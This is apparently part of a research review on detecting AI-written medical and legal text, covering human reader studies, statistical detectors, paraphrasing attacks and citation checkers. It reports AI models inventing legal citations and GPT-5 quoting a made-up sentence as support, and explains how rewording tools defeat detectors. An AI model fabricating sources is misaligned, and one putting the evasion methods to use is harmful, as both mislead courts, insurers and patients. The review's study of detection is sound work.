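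Scores also depend on the answers readers can choose from. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, Maier and colleagues, 2025), experts compared two German essays on the same topic, knowing that ChatGPT had written exactly one of them. They chose correctly 70 per cent of the time. Outside an experiment, readers rarely have a human-written version of the same document for comparison.

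Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave readers a harder task in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*. Five specialists in healthcare simulation, which uses staged scenarios to train clinicians, read introductions to articles in their field. They had to decide whether each was entirely human, lightly edited by AI, heavily edited by AI, written by AI from human notes, or entirely AI. They were right 19 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20 per cent. The urologists scored much higher, but their result was also close to chance. The five options are more realistic because many authors now write part of a text themselves and leave part to a model. Even in the simplest cases, where a text was entirely human or entirely AI and the specialists called it one or the other, they were right only 8 times out of 31.

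Some readers may be better than others. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices and found that people's accuracy was close to chance in most of them. In one exception, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. By Ramos's calculation, only 2 of the 24 results on text were significantly above chance. That count may be too low, because the calculation used the number of readers as the sample size, so a study with two readers could not reach significance even if both were perfect.

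Another study in the review suggests that readers may do worse in practice than in experiments. People who knew that their conversation partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people without that warning. The study had only 21 participants, but the concern applies to nearly every experiment, because participants are told to look for machine-written text, while an insurance clerk who opens a discharge summary usually has no such warning.

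### Recognising a machine is not recognising a falsehood

All the abstracts in the urology study described real research, so the result doesn't show how many invented trials the same eight people would fail to detect. It does matter to journals that require authors to disclose their use of AI.

The abstracts in Gao and colleagues' study come closer to fabrication, because ChatGPT made up the data in them. The numbers were plausible, with many more patients in studies of common diseases than in studies of rare ones. But the readers only had to say whether an abstract was original or generated, and they knew that some were generated. Gao and colleagues did not ask them whether they would have believed the results or used them to treat a patient.

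Readers trying to spot machine-written text may pay little attention to whether it is true. Doru and colleagues asked their experts to explain their choices. Repetition, redundancy and a lack of coherence played a large part in decisions to call an essay machine-written, while errors in the content made little difference to the experts' accuracy. Medical experts were right 72 per cent of the time and humanities scholars 65 per cent, a difference too small to show that medical knowledge helped. One would expect doctors to have a much clearer advantage in judging whether the essays were true.

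### Do people trust false medical advice?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this more directly. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an older model, answer them. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the team classed 56 per cent as high accuracy and 44 per cent as low. About 100 lay participants in each of three experiments then read a selection of the AI answers and the doctors' original ones.

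In the first experiment, participants identified the source about half the time. In the second, they rated their trust in each answer on a five-point scale without knowing its source. The low-accuracy AI answers scored 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85, but the difference was not significant. Participants called 87 per cent of the low-accuracy answers valid and were about as willing to follow them as to follow a doctor's advice.

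This is worrying, but "low accuracy" did not always mean false. Physicians rated the accuracy of each answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and three "maybes" were enough to put it in the low group. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have made them seem less trustworthy. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and someone with real symptoms might be more careful, or more anxious for an answer.

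In the third experiment, the team labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's, but the labels did not significantly affect their trust in low-accuracy ones. By contrast, the LLMs in the Mount Sinai study accepted more false claims when told that a senior clinician had confirmed them.

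*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) used claims that were more clearly true or false. The 405 Polish participants read two true texts and two false ones. One false text promoted drinking urine as a therapy, and the other claimed that 80 per cent of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each participant saw all four as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum discussion, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

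People could tell true texts from false ones, rating their believability at 3.15 and 2.52 on average. Format made no significant difference to the ratings of true texts, but false texts scored 2.17 as articles, 2.56 as ChatGPT conversations and 2.83 as forum posts. Since the false forum posts scored higher than the ChatGPT conversations, trust in AI alone can't explain the effect. A conversational style may make a false claim more believable, although the forum version also had a username that suggested medical expertise.

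The two studies are compatible because urine therapy is a well-known myth that many people have reason to doubt, whereas GPT-3's inaccurate answers were plausible replies to specific questions that most participants could not have answered themselves. Such answers would be more useful than a well-known myth to someone who wanted to deceive patients. Neither study tracked whether people acted on what they had read.

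### Lay readers and legal advice

The best comparable study in law, *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from ChatGPT and British lawyers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first two experiments, members of the public rated on a nine-point scale how confident they would feel acting on the advice. When they didn't know the source, they rated ChatGPT's advice higher, by 7.23 to 6.74 in the first experiment and 7.08 to 6.82 in the second. When they knew the source, the ratings did not differ significantly.

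In a third experiment, 110 other people judged who had written each answer and did significantly better than chance. People can therefore notice some difference between a chatbot's answers and a lawyer's, but on average they feel more confident acting on the chatbot's advice.

One question shows why that confidence could be misplaced. A man asked about a ticket his father had received under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer realised this was probably a mistake for section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that section prohibits. ChatGPT repeated the wrong name and described the section as a ban on causing unnecessary obstruction. Its answer read smoothly and gave no sign of a problem. However, the participants rated their willingness to act, so the averages don't show how many would have noticed such an error.

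### Why there is no figure for lawyers and judges

No published experiment appears to have asked practising lawyers or judges to tell machine-written legal documents from human-written ones, or real judgments from invented ones. None of the 30 studies in Ramos's review used legal text, but the review covered only part of the literature.

The closest experiment, *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), tested lawyers' attitudes. In it, 75 lawyers and law students assessed the correctness and language of legal documents, and they clearly preferred those they believed a human had written. Physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues showed a similar bias. Those who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know rated the two about equally. Such a bias could make professionals check suspicious documents more carefully,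 but it could also make them too trusting of a forged document that they take for human work.

Court records can't show how often readers detect false filings, because they don't identify the ones that everyone missed. The false citations in the Georgia murder case, for example, might have gone unnoticed without an appeal. The records may also omit cases in which a judge wrongly suspected a genuine filing and then dropped the matter.

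Even the successful detections are weak evidence of whether judges can recognise machine-written prose. In the Indian insolvency case, the Supreme Court found the errors by looking up the citations, which would have worked just as well if a person had invented them. To measure recognition, researchers would have to give lawyers documents whose origin only the researchers knew and, at least at first, no access to a case database.

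## Can detection software recognise it?

Software can recognise much of the machine-written medical and legal text that readers miss, at least when nobody has reworded it. Results vary widely with the model used to generate the text and the kind of document. Rewording can defeat some detectors almost completely. Honest professionals also write with AI, so a positive result is weak evidence of deception.

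### How a statistical detector works

Because LLMs favour likely tokens, their text tends to be predictable to other LLMs. A statistical detector runs a document through a reference model, which calculates the probability of every possible next token at each point. After "The patient was discharged home in stable", almost any model gives "condition" a high probability. Over a whole page, a human author usually chooses unlikely words more often than an LLM does. The detector turns the probabilities into a score and labels the document machine-written if the score falls on one side of a threshold. Unlike watermarking, this method needs no help from the company whose model wrote the text.

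Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, compare the main ways of calculating the score. Some detectors use the probability of each token that actually appears, or its rank in the model's list of guesses. Others use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here v is a token in the model's vocabulary, p(v) is the probability the model gives it, and Σ means adding up the results for all tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, but only 0.24 bits if one token has a 97 per cent probability and three others have 1 per cent each. The detector averages the entropy over the document, and a low average suggests that a machine wrote it.

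An unusual subject can make text look surprising to a language model, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Binoculars, a widely used general detector, corrects for this with two closely related LLMs. It divides how surprising the text is to one model by how surprising each model's predictions are to the other. It needs a fair amount of text, more than a two-line nursing entry provides. Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, found that its scores separated human from machine text better as the passage grew longer, up to somewhere between 256 and 512 tokens.

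The main alternative is a trained classifier, which learns from texts labelled as written by humans or machines. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) reports that these classifiers do very well on the kind of text they learned from and much worse on other kinds. Detectors without such training depend heavily on the choice of reference model.

### Two measures of accuracy

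Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent and guessing scores 50 per cent. A detector that scores below 50 per cent tends to rate human texts as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

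AUROC can be misleading because it gives equal weight to every possible threshold, including those at which the detector would wrongly flag a large share of human-written texts. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, argue that even modest false positive rates are unacceptable in practice. They also point out that users must set the threshold before seeing the documents. A more useful measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of machine-written texts the detector catches when it may wrongly flag, for example, only one human text in 1,000.

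### Why general detectors fail on specialist text

Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on medical and legal text in *DivScore*, a paper named after the detector they built. They took 1,000 human-written texts from each of four collections. For the hospital notes and the Australian legal documents, they had an LLM continue from the first third of each text and compared its continuation with the rest of the original. For the two question-and-answer collections, an LLM answered the same questions as the human authors.

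The table shows the results, in per cent, for text by GPT-4o. Recall is at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Collection | Binoculars AUROC | DivScore AUROC | Binoculars recall | DivScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 98.3 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 90.4 |
| Biomedical research questions | 95.4 | 99.9 | 5.1 | 94.5 |
| Australian legislation and judgments | 38.5 | 98.9 | 0.5 | 69.6 |
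| Legal questions from a website | 95.1 | 99.8 | 27.7 | 88.0 |

Binoculars did worse than chance on the Australian documents, usually scoring the genuine ones as more machine-like than GPT-4o's. AUROC alone is not enough to judge a detector. On the biomedical answers, Binoculars had a high AUROC of 95.4 per cent but caught only about one machine-written answer in 20 at the strict threshold.

Chen and colleagues explain the failures with a comparison of three kinds of text: what people write (P), what the detector's reference model predicts (Q), and what the LLM that produced the machine text writes (Q′). By their account, AUROC rises with

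δ = D(P‖Q′) − D(Q‖Q′)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Detection works when people write less like the source LLM than the reference model does. In law, a judge and GPT-4o may use many of the same set phrases, while a small general model has seen few Australian judgments. The first term then shrinks and the second grows. If the two are equal, the AUROC is 50 per cent, and if the second is larger, it falls below that.

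This explanation is plausible, but the proof assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that the detector uses the predictions of a single model, whereas Binoculars uses two. The subject matter also can't be the whole cause. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the machine versions of the Australian documents, Binoculars had an AUROC of 98.3 per cent and a recall of 74.5 per cent, close to DivScore's 77.3 per cent. The formula allows for this because δ depends on the source LLM, so any claim about how well a detector works on legal text needs to name the model that wrote the text.

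Other studies also disagree about how well detectors work on legal text. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that Binoculars and two similar detectors did fairly well on average in unfamiliar fields but significantly worse on legal text. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors on Chinese text, suggests instead that the limited vocabulary and fixed structure of legal writing may expose machine-written text more consistently. The difference could come from the language, the source models or the type of legal document.

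### How DivScore works

DivScore uses two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. One is the general version, and the other has had extra training on medicine and law. The score for a text x is

DivScore(x) = H(x) / CE(x)

H(x) is the entropy of the adapted model's predictions, averaged over the text. CE(x) is the cross-entropy, which measures how far the two models disagree. At each point in the text it equals −Σ p(v) log p\*(v), where p(v) is the probability that the general model gives to token v and p\*(v) is the probability that the adapted model gives it. The detector averages this over the text too. (The formulas in the paper include only the token that actually appears. The entropy values it reports are too large for that version, so the software probably adds up all possible tokens, as the standard definition does.)

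A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The adapted model's predictions should have little uncertainty on machine-written text in its field, which makes the entropy low, and should differ from the general model's, which makes the cross-entropy high. For machine-written hospital notes, entropy averaged 0.46 and cross-entropy 3.56, giving a score of 0.13. For human-written notes, the averages were 0.88 and 2.80, giving 0.31. When Chen and colleagues replaced the adapted model with an ordinary chat version of Mistral, the scores were much closer, at 0.54 and 0.63.

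Chen and colleagues trained the adapted model on synthetic data. They collected 22,000 medical questions written by GPT-4o and about 24,000 legal ones from consultations, a Reddit forum and a set that GPT-4 had based on Australian cases. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the answers, and the team fine-tuned Mistral on them. The method resembles the German pipeline of Bashir and colleagues, but Chen's team aimed to recognise machine-written text.

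Training on synthetic answers gave DivScore an average AUROC 7.1 per cent higher than that of the version without adaptation, and 18.6 per cent higher than that of versions fine-tuned on human medical and legal writing. Training on human text therefore made the detector worse than no adaptation, probably because it made human writing more predictable to the model. A version trained only on medical answers still reached 99.2 per cent on GPT-4o's Australian legal text. DivScore seems to have learned more about how LLMs write on specialist subjects than about the law. If so, its developers may have to retrain it as LLMs change their style.

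DivScore's recall fell to 42.8 per cent on Australian legal text written by OpenAI's o3-mini. All four source models date from 2024 or early 2025, and all the texts were in English.

### A search through 100,000 documents

Suppose an insurer or a court service checks 100,000 documents, 1,000 of them written by a machine. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag 99 of the 99,000 human-written documents. The number of correct detections depends on the detector's recall, and the next table uses Chen and colleagues' figures for text by GPT-4o.

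| Detector and documents | Machine texts caught | Machine texts missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, Australian law | 5 | 995 | 99 | 5% |
| DivScore, Australian law | 696 | 304 | 99 | 88% |
| Binoculars, hospital notes | 684 | 316 | 99 | 87% |
| DivScore, hospital notes | 904 | 96 | 99 | 90% |

Every row has the same number of false alarms, but for Binoculars on Australian law they outnumber the correct detections by about 20 to one. Even DivScore would wrongly flag 99 people.

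The share of correct flags also depends on how common machine-written text is. If only 100 of the 100,000 legal documents were machine-written, DivScore would flag about 70 of them, but it would also flag 100 human-written ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is hard to guarantee. Each of Chen and colleagues' tests had 1,000 human texts, so the threshold depended on the one or two that looked most machine-like. With documents from another hospital or court, the same threshold could easily produce several times as many false alarms. Many tools also aim for a less strict rate. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) presents a public website where users can select a field, such as law, and a false positive rate. The default is 5 per cent, which in the example would mean 4,950 false alarms and at most 1,000 correct detections.

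### What rewording does to detection

Someone who wants to hide a text's origin can have software reword it. When Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o's texts, paraphrasing cut DivScore's recall on Australian law from 69.6 to 3.4 per cent. With that recall, DivScore would catch 34 machine-written documents in the search above and raise 99 false alarms. Chen and colleagues call it robust, partly because its AUROC on Australian law was still 88.1 per cent after paraphrasing. On hospital notes, recall fell from 96.4 per cent (90.4 per cent in the study's main results) to 12.8 per cent. Swapping individual words did less damage but still cut recall by more than half in both collections.

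In a 2026 study, Shportko and Verbitsky also found that detectors did worse after a commercial tool reworded 201 machine-written texts. They measured F1, which combines the share of machine-written texts caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. It fell from 0.75 to 0.55 for the detector Binoculars and from 0.81 to 0.67 for their best combination of detectors.

*Humanization of AI-generated abstracts in oral radiology* (Alencar-Palha, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero, a commercial detector, on abstracts that chatbots wrote for 30 published radiology papers. GPTZero gave these abstracts average AI scores of 71 to 86 per cent. After they were reworded by services designed to make AI text seem human, the averages fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. The human-written originals averaged 10.6 per cent, so the detector could no longer tell the two groups apart.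 The study used older chatbots and only one detector.

Rewording a forged document can introduce errors into details that need to be right. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) checked 11 commercial rewording tools in October 2026. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35 to 65 per cent of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, but the tools also changed numbers or names in 11 to 58 per cent of the documents that had them. A changed dose in a forged discharge summary could contradict the rest of the file, and a changed date or party name in a forged brief could make a genuine citation inaccurate. These errors are only a partial safeguard, because an open model in the same study kept at least 97 per cent of the numbers and names.

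### Statistical traces in synthetic clinical notes

Synthetic hospital notes can differ from real ones in ways that software can measure. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, published in May 2026, started with 4.6 million real notes, which three small open models reworded. The researchers compared style in a sample of about 6,000.

The synthetic notes were noticeably shorter than the originals, but their sentences were longer and scored as harder to read. The models tended to leave out terms for medical devices and for spaces and junctions in the body, and to add more general descriptive ones. They sometimes made up names and dates to replace those the hospital had removed from the originals, and they had trouble with shorthand. In one case, a model confused blood pressure values with breathing rates.

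These are average differences between large groups of notes, and the researchers did not test whether they could identify an individual note as synthetic. Real notes vary widely in length, so a short one is not suspicious in itself. The models had about 8 billion parameters each and were told to produce "high-quality" text, which probably made the notes tidier than real ones. A pipeline that deliberately makes its notes untidy, like NHS England's, would probably leave fewer such traces.

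In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) tested detection on individual documents. They extracted the medical facts from 4,212 reports in English and French and had open models write new reports from those facts. A classifier they trained on these texts identified the author as human or machine with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for nine physicians and medical students. The urologists studied by Hack and colleagues also did little better than chance.

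The test favoured the classifier, however, because a single model, Phi-4, had written all the machine reports in its training and test data, and because half of the reports were machine-written. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the 99,000 human reports in the 100,000-document search, it would raise 1,980 false alarms and make about 980 correct detections.

A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply when the type of text changes. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), one classifier was trained on ChatGPT's answers in one collection. Its accuracy fell to near chance on another collection, whichever LLM had written the text. Another classifier performed well on both collections.

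### Tests on the newest models

Newer LLMs have made some of the older detectors unreliable. Wang and colleagues took 38 passages from American government news and speeches of 2026 and had two 2026 models rewrite them in stereotypical LLM prose. On these texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 37 per cent, and Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text with alternatives that a model might have written, had one of 39 per cent. Both tended to score the machine versions as more human than the originals. The researchers don't know why, but they ruled out differences in line breaks as the cause.

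Jev, a general-purpose AI model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, did much better when the researchers asked it who had produced the text. Its AUROC was 94 per cent on the full set of 92 passages, including older ones, and 86 per cent after an open model had reworded the machine versions. But it also called 24 per cent of the human originals machine-written at its natural cut-off, a probability of one half.

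The best results come from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026), which tested leading LLMs on 36,427 documents from 24 public test collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97 per cent and flagged no human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, though the study found that general LLMs matched its product.

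In the 100,000-document search, a detector that performed like Gemini would make about 970 correct detections and raise 10 false alarms. These results may not hold for medicine and law, because the collections contained essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and academic writing, but apparently no clinical notes or court documents. The false positive rate may also be higher on new material. Gemini flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had judged human, although some of those flags may have been correct.

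Forged records often carry old dates, which could affect the verdict of an LLM used as a detector. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date earlier than the first LLMs as a reason that a text must be human. When it did so for human texts that an LLM had rewritten, it identified the prose correctly only 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.3 per cent normally. The date may not have caused the errors, since changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four of its verdicts on the prose. Nobody seems to have tested backdated medical records.

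### What a positive result proves

A positive result is evidence that an LLM had some part in the wording, but it doesn't show how large a part, and people disagree about how much should count. The collections that Desai and colleagues used label any human text edited by an LLM as machine prose, even if only 2 per cent of the words changed. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain level.

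Detectors often flag honest use of AI for editing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of human abstracts that an LLM had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. Fewer than 4 per cent of machine-written abstracts remained detectable after tools meant to evade detection had reworded them. An author who follows a journal's rules and uses AI only to correct the English may therefore be more likely to be accused than someone who disguises a machine-written paper.

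Other tools are less sensitive to editing. Cheng, Lin and colleagues also used three free detectors to score the healthcare articles that their specialists had judged. Average AI scores for lightly edited human text ranged from 3 to 25 per cent, depending on the detector. Text that an LLM had written from an author's own notes scored 63 to 90 per cent. For fully machine-written text, one detector averaged only 50 per cent, while the other two averaged more than 92 per cent.

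Wang and colleagues cite results for two detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on *ARB* (2026), a collection of matched human and machine texts. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the detectors caught 91 to 94 per cent of directly generated text, but only 15 to 31 per cent of human text that an LLM had rewritten. One detector can therefore flag an edited paragraph that another misses. Paraphrasing software can also cause detectors to flag an honest writer's work. According to *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), detectors that flagged 1 per cent of untouched human documents flagged up to 20 per cent of paraphrased ones, although several detectors were hardly affected.

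Desai and colleagues tried to separate the wording of a text from its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 judged with 97 per cent accuracy whether a person or an AI had come up with the content. This could help a doctor who decides what a letter should say and lets an LLM write it. It would be less useful against a forger, who, like the doctor, may supply the content. The models also treated precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas, and a good forgery contains plenty of such detail.

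Detectors rely mainly on surface features of language and do not evaluate meaning, as Doğan and Doğan point out in *From the Turing Test to AI detectors* (2026). A flag also becomes weaker evidence of forgery as more professionals use LLMs for routine writing. Suppose doctors honestly used an LLM to draft 20,000 documents and fraudsters used one to forge another 100. A perfect detector would flag all 20,100, and only about one flag in 200 would point to a forgery. After a flag, an insurer or judge could reasonably ask how the author wrote the document and check its contents, but the flag alone would not justify an accusation of fraud.

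## Can the claims and citations be checked instead?

Software can usually detect when a cited court decision does not exist. It is much less reliable at checking whether a real decision supports what a lawyer says about it. Medical claims are even harder to check automatically, because no register lists which ones are true.

Claim checking works no matter who wrote the text, so it also catches human mistakes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI citation checkers on excerpts from American appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One checker found more than ten real mistakes by the lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe.

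### Four checks on one citation

An American case citation gives the names of the parties, the volume and first page of the law reports that printed the decision, and the year. Lawyers often add the exact page that supports their point. Any of these can be wrong while the rest are right.

Here is a passage from an imaginary brief. The case, the law reports and the quotation are all invented.

> A clinic that fails to mention a risk must pay damages even if the patient would have agreed to the operation anyway. *Ashdown v. Merrow Clinic*, 52 Invented Reports 310, 318 (2009) ("a patient is entitled to know of any material risk").

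Software first checks whether the case exists by searching a database of decisions for Ashdown v. Merrow Clinic. If it finds nothing, the case may be fictitious, or the database may be incomplete. This check would have exposed the invented decisions in Mata v. Avianca.

Next, the software checks whether the citation belongs to the case. Suppose there is an Ashdown decision, but the case that starts on page 310 of volume 52 is a dispute about a garden fence. The name and the numbers then come from different cases. Liu and colleagues give a real example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the numbers lead to Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

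If the name and numbers match, the software can open the decision and search for the quotation, ideally on page 318. This is easy if the database holds the full text and marks where each printed page begins.

The last check is whether the decision supports the statement. Suppose the court did write those words on page 318, but then refused to award damages because the patient would have agreed to the operation anyway. The citation passes the first three checks, but the court decided the opposite of what the brief claims. A text search can't detect this, because the quotation is genuine. A person or an LLM has to read the decision, and the LLM may misjudge it.

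Liu and colleagues sort the false citations found in real filings into five kinds. A citation may lead to no case, combine the name of one case with the numbers of another, give the wrong page, misquote the decision, or misrepresent what the court decided. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the project, explains that a database look-up can find the first two kinds, but finding the others requires the text of the decision.

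Software with access to the judgments could have caught all six false citations in the Indian insolvency case without understanding insolvency law, because each would have failed a check before the last one.

### The available tools

CourtListener, a free collection of American court decisions run by a non-profit, has a look-up service that other software can use. A checker extracts the citations from a document, sends them to the service and reports which ones match a decision.

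LawDroid CiteCheck AI looks up citations in CourtListener. In a test described in LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), it flagged the citations the reviewer had made up, but also several the reviewer knew were real. Some of these had only a Westlaw number, which the tool could not find in CourtListener, and it gave them the same warning as the invented cases. Others failed because the brief had abbreviated a party's name.

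Several companies sell tools that they say can do more. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's column for American lawyers, lists one that is supposed to find misquotations and misrepresented decisions as well as invented cases. Some of the listed tools are free, while another starts at $19.99 per document. The column describes their features but does not compare their accuracy.

Charlotin has used his database of court cases to develop a checker called PelAIkan, which he describes as an automated reference checker that also detects hallucinations. He attaches its reports to some entries in the database as examples. It does not seem to have a published error rate, so its accuracy is unknown.

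Westlaw and Lexis have to publish genuine decisions that discuss false citations, so both now put a warning at the top of those decisions. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw's notice in June 2026 described the citations as unverified and "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel". It also said that they are not attributable to the court and that links are unavailable. Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark.

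Both services had occasionally linked an invented case to a real case with the same citation. Lexis planned to prevent this by not linking suspect citations. It also planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation in a decision and see whether the problem was the whole citation, the case name, a quotation or the description of the ruling.

These warnings appear only after somebody notices the false citation. On 5 June 2026 Lexis had 889 decisions with its older warning, and Westlaw had 797 with its own.

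### How often the checkers are wrong

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of AI checkers by planting errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from the old briefs. They added 300 LLM-written statements about what a case had decided and verified them by hand. Five models with access to CourtListener and web search then looked for errors in a test set of 390 texts. The table shows the percentage of errors that three of the models found.

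| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citation does not exist | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.1 |
| The name and numbers do not match | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.1 |
| The page is wrong | 52.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| The quotation is wrong | 95.2 | 78.6 | 31.0 |
| The case is misrepresented | 83.2 | 60.3 | 45.8 |

The perfect scores for nonexistent citations slightly overstate performance, because the researchers used law reports that do not exist, whereas an LLM may well name a real series. But made-up numbers in a real series may point to a different case, and GPT-5 and Gemini also found every citation that did so.

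Wrong page references were hard to detect partly because about a fifth of the decisions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The quotation test was also hard because the researchers had replaced only one or two words with synonyms.

False alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic running the newer model Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1 per cent of the passages it flagged, but it found only 62.8 per cent of the errors. In ordinary briefs, which presumably contain fewer errors than the test set, a larger share of the flags would be false.

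Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free database. The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's look-up service could not find. Gemini flagged 65.9 per cent of them as false, GPT-5 25 per cent and Claude Code about 11 per cent. The better checkers searched other sources before classifying a citation. GPT-5, for example, confirmed a 2006 ruling from South Carolina by finding another court's decision that cited it.

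*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) studied whether models can tell if a court decision supports a statement. Verma gave the models the passage and the text of the cited page or case, so they did not have to search for anything. Some citations were genuine, and in others Verma had replaced the whole case or changed only the page number.

The 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100 per cent of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40 per cent of the wrong pages in opinions.

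The models often accepted a page because it was on the right general topic. One passage quoted a court's remark that "statements must be analyzed in context", from page 364 of a decision about a casino company. Verma changed the page to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a made-up sentence as if it were on that page. In roughly two thirds of GPT-5's misses, its explanation cited an express statement that was not on the page. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably believe it.

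Many of these misses could have been caught without an LLM. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage with a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92 per cent of the time, which an ordinary text search would have shown. It therefore makes sense to use exact searches wherever possible and use a model only to judge whether the source supports the claim.

When Verma also told the models to check the page more strictly, they caught more errors, but every model rejected more genuine citations. The same trade-off appears between models. In a brief with 40 sound citations, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would wrongly flag about six and Claude Opus 4.6 about two, at the rates Verma measured under the original instructions. But GPT-5.4 missed only 18 per cent of the wrong pages in briefs, while Opus missed 46 per cent.

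A wrong page number is often a harmless slip, so these figures do not measure how well the models would detect a seriously misleading description of a case. Some of the altered pages may also have supported the statement by chance. Three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 per cent of the time. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but newer models did not always do so in this test, and without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5.

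Someone who wants to mislead a court can run a free citation checker before filing and replace any citation that fails with a real case that does not say what they claim. Misrepresenting a real case is the hardest error for software to detect. Verma acknowledges that the findings could help people write errors that are harder to detect.

### Why searching a legal database is not enough

Legal research companies have presented retrieval as a solution to hallucination in their AI tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). But an answer can link to a real case and still misdescribe it.

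In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such tools on more than 200 legal questions. The tools gave false answers between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, with Lexis+ AI at the lower end and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research at the upper end. An answer counted as false if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, so the figures include much more than invented cases.

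Magesh and colleagues explain why retrieval is difficult in law. Search software usually looks for text that resembles the question, but whether a decision applies also depends on the court, the date and any special conditions. Some questions have no single document that answers them. Even with the right document, a model may apply a general rule that was common in its training data instead of the exception stated in the document.

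In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion-law standard from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A look-up would find the case, which is real but no longer the law. Westlaw and Lexis sell citators, services that record how later courts have treated a decision. CourtListener does not provide this information, so a free checker can confirm that an overruled case exists without showing that it was overruled.

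The test is now mainly of historical interest. Magesh and colleagues finished it in April 2024, and according to LLRX, Lexis and Westlaw have since released newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel. Both companies also disputed the results.

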